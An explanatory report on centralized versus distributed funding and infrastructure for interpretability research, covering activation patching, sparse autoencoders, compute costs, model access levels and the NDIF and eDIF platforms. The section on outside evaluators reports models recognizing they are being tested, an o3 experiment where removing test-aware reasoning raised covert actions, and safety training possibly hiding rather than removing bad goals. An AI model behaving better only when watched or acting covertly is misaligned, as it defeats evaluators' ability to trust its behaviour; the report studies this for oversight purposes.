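# Centralized and distributed organization of public research into neural network internals

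## What is interpretability research, and what would centralizing it mean?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. Engineers choose a network's structure, training data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it follows. Instead, the training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. The finished network may translate, write software or prove theorems, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone why it gave a particular answer. Researchers were studying the internals of image-recognition networks by the mid-2010s, and work on large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, grew rapidly after 2020.

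AI companies now do much of the interpretability research, alongside university groups, nonprofits and start-ups. Governments and philanthropies pay for some of it so that everybody can use the results. They could build one large institution, hand out many small grants, or do something in between. Which arrangement makes sense depends a good deal on what the research physically requires.

### Weights, activations and access

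A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to them. The weights are the numbers that training produced. They determine every computation and stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, and they disappear after the run unless somebody saves them.

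Internal access means being able to read and change a model's weights or activations. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website has no internal access, because they can only send and receive text. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights of an open-weight model and inspect or alter everything. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a service.

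Activation patching is an experiment that helps locate information inside a model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two landmarks. The experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in", for which the right continuation is "Paris", and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally continue with "Rome", but replaces the activations in one place, such as the output of the sixth layer, with those from the Louvre run. The later layers then compute from the replaced activations. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. If the prediction doesn't change, the information is probably elsewhere, or a backup component does the same job. Repeating the procedure layer by layer gives a rough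 map of where the model handles the fact.

To grade a patch, researchers can compute how much of the gap between the two runs it closes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses this formula:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the score in the run that supplies the activation, and "corrupted" is the score in the run that receives it, before patching. For example, suppose the score measures how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", and it is +4 in the Louvre run, −4 in the Colosseum run and +2 after the patch. The patch restores 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75%.

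A patch only reveals components that treat the two prompts differently. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum reveals the parts of the model that track the landmark, but not the parts that make it answer with a city. The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a model needs two components together to produce an answer. Copying either one from the good run into the bad run changes nothing, so the experimenter might dismiss both. Copying either one from the bad run into the good run breaks the answer, which reveals that both are needed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covered models of up to 6 billion weights, found that the choice of metric and method could change the conclusion.

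Researchers can't do any of this through a chat window, because they have to change a model's internal values while it runs. Each patch normally requires another run. This takes little compute on a small model, but testing every component of a large one takes so much that researchers use faster approximations instead.

Patching locates information in a network but doesn't reveal what the patched numbers mean. Many neurons, units whose activation is a single number, respond to several seemingly unrelated things, although early researchers hoped each would stand for one concept. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry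 is zero, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few nonzero entries. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and the weight λ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accuracy. Each entry in z becomes a candidate "feature", which researchers, or increasingly another language model, name based on the passages that activate it most.

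### What the field can and cannot explain

Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* reports that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, used the method to find more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the company's researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also traced some chains of features, which they call circuits. For example, when a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin".

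*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the most widely shared list of what remains to be done, also describes other successes. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies internal computation. Researchers worked out that a tiny network had learned to add numbers using Fourier transforms, a method no person would use for the task. Others extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

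These results cover little of what a model does. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while companies now sell models as agents that take many steps in changing environments. Even the features are approximate. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. So the autoencoder had missed something the model uses, and nobody knows how much of it matters for safety.

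Explanations that look finished also get overturned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, gives an example involving small networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023, a second team called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. If an analysis of a much larger commercial model finds no mechanism for deception but leaves most of the computation unexamined, the result is weak evidence that no such mechanism exists.

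Barez and colleagues write that whether any of this makes AI safer is "largely untested". They cite a 2026 experiment in which automated investigators predicted a model's behavior no better with tools for reading activations than by reading transcripts. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, blame the field's standards more than its methods, and want researchers to judge a finding by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability.

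Researchers do not even agree on the basic unit of study. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. The best-known puzzling neuron, in an early image model, responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He argues that most neurons can be understood directly, which would make sparse autoencoders an unnecessary step. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements suggesting that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe, though that study also comes from Goodfire and has Cammarata as a co-author. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim. According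 to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings is understood.

This disagreement matters to funders because an institution that had spent its first budget on training very large sparse autoencoders would now be unsure whether it had spent the money well.

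### Should the public pay?

The economic argument for public funding is that interpretability research benefits many people besides those who do it. A reliable way to inspect a model would help regulators, competing developers, scientists who want to learn from a network trained on their data, and people who never use AI but are affected by it. A company can charge for only part of that benefit. The field also lacks some shared resources. Biologists study a few species, such as the fruit fly, in great depth so that their findings build on one another. Sharkey and colleagues would like an equivalent network for interpretability that needs little compute to run, has open training data, and comes in several copies trained from different random starting points. They found no consensus on which network that should be. A developer has little commercial reason to supply one for everyone else.

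Independence is the other argument. Sharkey and colleagues warn that corporations publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the findings. Their example is the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told a committee of the UK House of Lords in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim the survey calls false and describes as lobbying against regulation. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the survey, so it is hard to put the warning down to academic jealousy. (Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, paid for the work.)

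Companies already fund interpretability research, and if they have the models, the staff and a reason to spend, a public program could end up paying for work that would have happened anyway. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the models' growing power, and compares the goal to an MRI scan that would catch most of a model's dangerous tendencies before release. He writes that Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, mentions investments in interpretability start-ups, and urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more. He also expects customers in some industries to pay for models whose decisions can be explained. He asks governments for transparency rules and export controls on chips, but not for research money.

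That objection is strongest for work on a company's own newest model, where the developer holds the weights and outsiders would start far behind. It is weaker for replication, shared test cases and negative results, which bring a company little revenue and sometimes embarrass it. In his essay, Amodei himself calls for many more academic and independent researchers and writes that much of the work does not need huge computing resources. The corporate timetable is also no reason for the public to stand back. In November 2026, just before Amodei's target year, Barez and colleagues judged that one of the leading methods for tracing circuits was not yet feasible for the largest models. The method takes thousands of hours of processor time on a model of 9 billion weights.

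A harder objection is that money spent on interpretability can't be spent on testing models from the outside, monitoring them in use or training them better. Barez and colleagues, who work in the field, advise anyone planning a large investment to first estimate how much safety it would add compared with those other uses. Nobody has a good estimate, which is a reason to prefer arrangements that a funder can change or stop.

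### What "centralized" can mean

A proposal to centralize this research may concern any of five separate choices. The first is who funds it, which could be a single agency, a group of governments, or various foundations. The second is who sets the questions, which matters because researchers disagree about whether to study neurons or features. The third is who employs the researchers, and whether they have to leave a university or company to take part. The fourth is whether models and hardware sit in one place or many. This choice affects cost because patching experiments require somebody to keep each model running on machines that allow internal access. The fifth is who decides whether and when a result, a tool, or a set of weights becomes public.

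This report discusses five forms of organization. A CERN-style facility, named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a jointly funded central institution with expensive shared equipment and many visiting users. A DARPA-style program, named after the US defense research agency, runs for a limited period, and its officials set the problems, select teams, and can redirect or end their work. A focused research organization, or FRO, is a full-time nonprofit team that exists for a few years to build one tool, dataset or method for public use. Open grants go to many independent teams that propose their own projects. A shared platform runs hardware and models centrally for researchers who log in remotely, as the US-based National Deep Inference Fabric does with open-weight models.

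The table gives the usual pattern for each; real examples vary.

| Form | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who employs the researchers | Where models and hardware sit | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-style facility | Several governments together | Users propose, the facility's committees choose | Mostly the users' home institutions | At the facility | Users, under common rules |
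| DARPA-style program | One agency | The agency | Universities, companies, nonprofits | Usually with each team | Teams, within contract terms |
| FRO | One or a few funders | The plan agreed at the start | The FRO | At the FRO or in rented data centers | The FRO |
| Open grants | One or many funders | Each applicant | Home institutions | With each team | Each team |
| Shared platform | Often one main funder | Each user | Home institutions | On the platform | Each user, under platform rules |

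No row in the table centralizes every part of a whole field's work. A DARPA-style program centralizes the choice of problems but leaves people and machines where they are. A shared platform does nearly the reverse. An FRO looks the most centralized because one team does everything, but it is small, and a government could fund ten of them, each with a different idea of what a feature is.

A funder also cannot always make the five choices separately. Suppose a public program wants to study a closed model. The developer holds the weights, so it can attach conditions to access, including a say over what the researchers publish. The government would then be paying for the work while a company partly controlled the release of the results, and the independence that justified the spending would depend on the access agreement.

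## What models and computing does the research need?

The models and computing a researcher needs depend on what they want to find out. A chat window is enough to learn whether a model can solve a certain puzzle. To learn when during training the model became able to solve it, the researcher needs copies of the model saved at many stages, and usually the training text too.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it can answer |
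|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | Can the model solve this problem at all? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next token is | Does the model prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one? |
| Activations and weights | Read and change the internal computation | Which layer carries the information that the landmark is the Louvre? |
| Gradients | Calculate how a small change in any internal number would change the output | Which of thousands of components are worth patching? |
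| Training checkpoints and data | Examine saved copies from earlier in training and the text the model learned from | When did an ability appear, and which documents taught it? |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out how open a model has to be for common kinds of research. A closed model is enough for an existence proof, because a single success shows that a machine can do the task. For mechanistic interpretability, a closed model is never enough, and an open-weight model is only sometimes enough.

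Closed models also cause problems for researchers who study only behavior. The company can change the model without notice. On one test of recognizing primes, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison. A hidden prompt, a filter or a search tool may also affect a reply, so the researcher can't be sure that the network itself produced the behavior.

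A model's output probabilities show preferences that its reply doesn't. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is another word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that has offered full probabilities, and of none that supplies internal states. Companies have a security reason to withhold probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

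Researchers who run a model themselves can also compute gradients, which make the patching experiments described earlier much cheaper. To estimate what would happen if the experimenter copied an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, researchers compute

estimated effect ≈ (a_Louvre − a_Colosseum) · g

Here a is the activation in each run, and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as that activation changes in the Colosseum run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, give an estimate for every component. The formula assumes that the score changes in proportion to the activation, so researchers still check the estimates for the most promising components by patching them.

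Researchers can't tell from a model's weights alone where a behavior came from. They often also need the training data, checkpoints, or several copies of the model trained from different random starting points. Most developers of open-weight models withhold these. Michaelov and colleagues name three model families that come with data, code and checkpoints: Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. The chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use run on other models.

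### The arithmetic for a 70-billion-weight model

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up 140 GB. The A100, a data-center GPU (the kind of processor that runs most neural networks), has up to 80 GB of memory, so two can hold the weights with 20 GB left for everything else. The RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in universities, has 24 GB, so the weights alone nearly fill six cards. A model with a trillion weights needs 2 TB, or 25 A100s, which means linking several machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) notes that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory but slightly changes the computation the researcher is trying to study.

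Activations take up little space in some experiments and an enormous amount in others. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, as Meta's Llama 3 70B does. At 2 bytes per number, one token produces about 16 KB at each layer, and a 20-token prompt produces about 26 MB across all 80 layers. A patching experiment therefore needs almost no storage. The expense comes from keeping 140 GB of weights loaded while the researcher decides what to try next. Researchers can share that cost by sending short experiments to the same loaded copy, as they do on the National Deep Inference Fabric and its European counterpart, eDIF.

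Sparse autoencoders need far more data because they are trained on activations from a huge amount of text. At 16 KB per token, one layer produces about 16 TB of activations for a billion tokens, and all 80 layers produce about 1,300 TB.

### What the large autoencoder releases took

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, was the first public collection of autoencoders on this scale. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and a few layers of the 27-billion-weight version. The team used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million GB) of activations. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one position in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model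 took up about 100 TB, partly because the team stored each number in 32 bits instead of 16.

They kept the activations to train many autoencoders on them with different settings. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating it again. The disks also had to be fast, since training a single autoencoder on the 9-billion-weight model without delays meant reading more than a gigabyte per second.

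GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Four A100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about four years to do a fifth of that, or about 6 × 10²² operations.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers more models and harder methods than its predecessor. The team trained autoencoders on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. They also trained transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation with a sparse version that is easier to trace, and some networks that span several layers. With a simple method, the compute for a multi-layer network grows with the square of the number of layers. Specialized code made that growth close to linear, but the number of weights in the network still grows with the square. Even with Google's hardware, the team has so far trained and released full cross-layer transcoders,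 its most ambitious tracing tool, only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights.

Other developers have also released autoencoders. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 14 groups of them for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family, covering all layers of each model. The comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates that both Gemma Scope releases and Qwen-Scope used training data that the companies keep private, so outsiders can use these autoencoders but can't reproduce them exactly. That paper's own autoencoders for Qwen models were trained on a public dataset.

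A university group has enough computing to train a single autoencoder for a small model. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained an autoencoder on one layer of a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model in about 29 hours on four A100s. A similar autoencoder for a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model took 44 hours on eight A100s.

Better methods may reduce the storage needed. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested whether an autoencoder needs fresh activations throughout its training or can reuse a smaller set. The study held the total number of training activations fixed, at up to 1.28 billion, and varied how many were distinct. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features did almost as well with 20 million activations, each used 64 times, as with 1.28 billion fresh ones. One with 128,000 features needed 160 million, only eight times fewer. On the 70-billion-weight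 model, a 64-fold reduction would shrink 21 TB of activations to about 330 GB, which fits on a laptop. But the study covered models of up to 8 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the ratio holds for larger ones.

Reusing data also makes it easier to miss rare features. If a feature appears with probability p at each token, the chance that a set of U independent tokens never contains it is (1 − p)^U. For a feature that appears once in 10 million tokens and a set of 20 million, that chance is about 14%, and repeating the set can't teach the autoencoder a feature that isn't in it. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide. The study's main measure, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, would barely change if a few rare features were missing, even though those might be the ones that matter to a safety researcher looking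 for signs of an unusual behavior.

Large autoencoder collections suit a single well-equipped team, which can train them once for everyone else to download. The team doesn't need to be a permanent institution, and companies have already released several such collections for free. But the companies chose which models to cover, and a public funder might prefer models with open training data.

### What academics have

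The most cited figures on academic hardware come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days for a machine, and 41% couldn't link several machines for one job. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, which can't hold a 70-billion-weight model, though four A100s can hold one comfortably. Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 of the much faster H100s.

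The researchers recruited a small sample through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the survey's percentages are rough. Still, 57% of respondents used GPUs to analyze models, so the survey covers people who do this work. It also reports that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with roughly $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Buying is the better deal only if researchers keep the machine busy, which is easier when several groups share it.

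Newer data suggest a similar scale. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers published at three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median capacity rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the rated speed of four A100 GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more. Papers with industry authors tended to report more capacity. About half of all 2025 papers left out the type of GPU, the number, or both.

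More hardware doesn't reliably lead to more influence. Chen and colleagues found that in 2020–2023 the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84–90% of the reported capacity each year but only 27–32% of the citations. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that projects with more GPU power were more likely to get into top venues. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues looked only at published papers, so they couldn't count projects that researchers abandoned or never started for lack of machines. Neither study isolates interpretability, where a clever experiment on a small model can still become influential.

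Public computing programs fill part of the gap. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that gives out computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. But use of the country's shared research computers has been uneven. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

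### Credits and seats

AI companies run their own programs for academics. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms, as of September 19, 2026, of 15 programs for academics, including some run by universities and public agencies. Of the ten that met the study's criteria, six give credits, two give seats (user accounts), one gives computing time, and one gives a mixture. AI companies run six of the ten, and none of these company programs offers computing time as its unit.

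Across the ten programs, Lavinda found three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, fewer than expected. The terms were vaguer about what happens after an award. Six programs didn't state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. So a funder who reads that a company has given away thousands of seats can't tell how much research resulted.

These numbers come from two AI-assisted passes through the documents, which matched perfectly on duration but differed on other items. One pass found that eight of the ten programs had no clear path from an award to use without further action by the university, and the other found nine, but the detailed classifications matched for only five programs. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.275 for that item and 0.231 for the number of eligibility conditions.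 The figure of eight or nine programs is therefore much less reliable than the one for duration.

Lavinda also followed a single award at one US university, where a company had granted 25 seats to a research team that Lavinda led. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked for approval, received an automated ticket, and eighteen days later still had no substantive reply. The case shows that a university can hold up a resource that a funder has already counted as delivered, though one case in which the researcher took part can't show how common such delays are.

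Interpretability researchers can't do patching with credits or seats for a company's ordinary service. General cloud credits are more useful because they can pay for machines that run open-weight models.

### Who can look inside closed models?

Government institutes and independent testers get more access to models than the public does, but they seldom get access to the internals. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (text in and out), grey-box access (some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations) and white-box access (activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model). They found that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access and give them days instead of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet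 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

The British institute receives recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, but early access does not necessarily include access to a model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks companies to let evaluators read activations and use the same internal controls as the companies' own staff. Apollo Research works with all the frontier AI companies on pre-release tests, so if it was still asking for this access in May 2026, companies probably weren't providing it routinely, though private arrangements may go further.

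Apollo Research's main example of what outsiders miss is a model's awareness that it is being tested. Models increasingly have this awareness, and may behave better because of it. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the time, its Mythos Preview model wrote that it might be in a test. Probes, simple classifiers that read activations, found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who saw only text would have missed most of this awareness. Both figures come from Anthropic's own analysis, which is itself a reason to let others check. Apollo Research also has a professional interest in deeper access.

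Companies can choose to give outside researchers deeper access to their models. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which ordinary users can't do. Removing passages where o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment changed only text, not the model's activations.

A company could also let outsiders run approved experiments on a model's internals through a controlled service while the weights stay on its own machines. Charnock and colleagues think that such services, together with legal agreements and audit records, could probably keep the risk of leaks manageable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends shared definitions of access levels so that companies and evaluators mean the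 same thing. A public program could pay for the secure facilities, but it would still need the developer's consent or a law requiring access.

### Do findings on open-weight models carry over?

If closed models stay closed, most public research will use open-weight ones, and its value for safety will depend partly on how similar open and closed models are. Methods seem to carry over fairly well from one model to another. Researchers have found features they could name in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Claude models, which come from four companies. Koriagin and colleagues saw the same leveling-off in all three Llama layers and all three Qwen models they tested. But with the same number of features, their autoencoders reproduced 79.6% of the variation in activations for a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model and only 74.3% for an 8-billion-weight one. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and frontier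 models are far larger than any of them.

Findings about a particular model transfer less well to other models. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model's internal state can change abruptly even when developers only add more training text from similar sources. Models from two different companies differ in much more than the amount of training text, so a map of where Llama stores its knowledge of landmarks can at best suggest where to look in Claude.

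Open-weight models would be somewhat more useful for this research if they were closer in ability to closed models. Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote their framework for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier, and Z.AI develops such models itself. A strong open-weight model is a reasonable substitute for a closed one when studying behavior that comes from general ability, as recognizing a test may. It is a poorer substitute when the behavior comes from a company's private training. Apollo Research warns that safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal. Experiments on a different model cannot show whether this has happened in a particular closed model.

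Developers could test how well findings carry over to their closed models without releasing any weights. An outside team would publish a method and a prediction based on open-weight models, and the developer would run the method on its closed model and report whether the prediction held. Both would have to agree beforehand to publish the result either way, since otherwise the developer could report only flattering results.

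## Can a shared platform serve scattered researchers?

The best-known shared platform for interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau directs at Northeastern University. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for it. NDIF consists of a remote service on GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a free programming library called NNsight, and a training program with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

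NDIF's builders argue that interpretability researchers study models that are too small and too weak. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) examines 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%, although much better open-weight models were already available. By 2024 the median newly released model was 10.3 times as large as the median model in the research papers, up from 2.7 times in 2019–2020. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering is part of the reason. To study a very large model, a researcher has to find many GPUs, split the model across them, and fit the experiment into the software that does the splitting.

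### Following one request

The patching experiment with the two landmarks shows how NDIF removes that work. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run after the sixth layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This changes the model's prediction for the Louvre from "Paris" to "Rome".

The researcher writes the experiment in Python on a laptop. NNsight downloads an outline of the model, with the names and dimensions of its parts but no weights, so the code can refer to the output of the sixth layer as if the model were on the laptop. At this stage, NNsight runs nothing and only records the requested operations in what is called the intervention graph.

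The graph lists the experiment's operations and the values each one needs. It connects to the model through two kinds of links. A "getter" takes a value out of the model's computation, such as the activation at the end of "Colosseum". A "setter" puts a value back in, here at the end of "Louvre". The links can't form a loop. An experimenter can use the output of layer 6 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because the model computes layer 6 before layer 20.

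With one extra setting in the code, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. An NDIF server places the request in the queue for the right model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights, every GPU receives the whole graph. The model runs as usual until it reaches the sixth layer. The software then gathers the slices of the activation, makes the researcher's change to the complete activation, splits it again and lets the model continue. NDIF stores only the values the researcher marked for saving, and the laptop downloads them.

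The graph also makes it safe for strangers to share a model. Anthropic's internal system for remote experiments, Garçon, runs whatever code a researcher writes. One user's code could interfere with another's, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only graphs of recorded operations, which leave the original model unchanged for the next user.

### Speed and waiting

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a machine reserved for a single researcher. They measured how long it took to get the model ready and then to patch a batch of 32 sentences.

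| Model | Where it ran | Getting ready | One patching run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reserved machine | 6.0 s | 0.33 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NDIF | 0.5 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reserved machine | 43.6 s | 1.99 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NDIF | 0.7 s | 2.37 s |

For a single experiment on the larger model, NDIF takes about 3 seconds and the reserved machine about 46. But each further run is roughly 0.4 seconds slower on NDIF, so the reserved machine catches up after about 114 runs. Speed is therefore a minor benefit for anyone who already has the hardware, and NDIF matters more to people without it.

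The team also tested Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers each run part of a model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer for editing and back, while NDIF edits them where the model runs and can return just the final score.

The weakest result came from a simulation of up to 100 simultaneous users of the 8B model. Typical waiting time grew roughly in line with the number of users, because the system handled requests one at a time. The requests were also small, each with a prompt of at most 24 tokens and saving the output of only one layer. NNsight lets a researcher send an entire training loop as one request, which could hold up everyone else for much longer. The team planned to combine several users' requests in a single run of the model.

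### How much do people use it?

By mid-2026 NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and two much larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1, as "warm". The service had one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each. The H200s have about 1,100 GB of memory in total. Llama 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits per weight and DeepSeek R1 needs at least 670 GB at 8 bits, so the H200 machine can't hold both at once. It also couldn't hold a trillion-weight model at 16 bits.

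Users are no longer limited to models that the staff choose. In autumn 2025 NDIF (2025) recruited testers for a system that lets researchers load models from Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. NDIF now offers this on demand, including for training checkpoints, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

It is hard to tell how much research has resulted from NDIF. The mid-2026 home page lists the number of published papers that used NDIF or NNsight as more than 110, while NDIF's list of research had 32 that spring. NNsight also works on a researcher's own hardware, so the larger figure probably includes many projects that never used the shared GPUs. The project reports more than 1,200 members in its online chat group and links with over 100 universities and labs, but neither figure counts active users. A funder would learn more from the number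 of people who run experiments each month, the models they use and how long they wait.

### The European pilot

The NSF-funded hardware is open only to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can install the software for free, and a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany used it to build a European version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's trial, which ran from May 12 to June 25, 2025, as part of a master's program, on one server with eight 48 GB RTX A6000 GPUs.

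Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the organizers chose 16 from seven countries: Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. They selected people who had experience in interpretability, needed substantial computing and proposed experiments that the server could handle. Use was light at first and rose to more than 700 requests on the busiest day, in late June. Most requests succeeded, though models sometimes froze, and some that ran across several GPUs crashed.

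Participants rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and all who replied wanted to keep their access. But Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. Half of the respondents estimated that the platform saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more, which is consistent with six people in total. These estimates are volunteers' guesses, and there was no comparison group. The request log is better evidence that the platform was useful, because it shows that people kept returning.

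The server used its memory poorly because two models couldn't share a GPU. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, needs about a quarter of a gigabyte but had a 48 GB card to itself. An 8-billion-weight model occupied two cards, and a 70-billion-weight model occupied the other five. At 16 bits per weight, the three models need about 157 GB of the server's 384 GB. Experiments also need some working memory, but much of the remainder sat idle.

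Downloads were the other bottleneck. Some participants waited up to 30 minutes for their activations, and the platform had no built-in way to train sparse autoencoders remotely, which many applicants had planned to do. Unless a platform lets people train autoencoders on the servers that host the model, it will mainly serve patching and other experiments that return little data.

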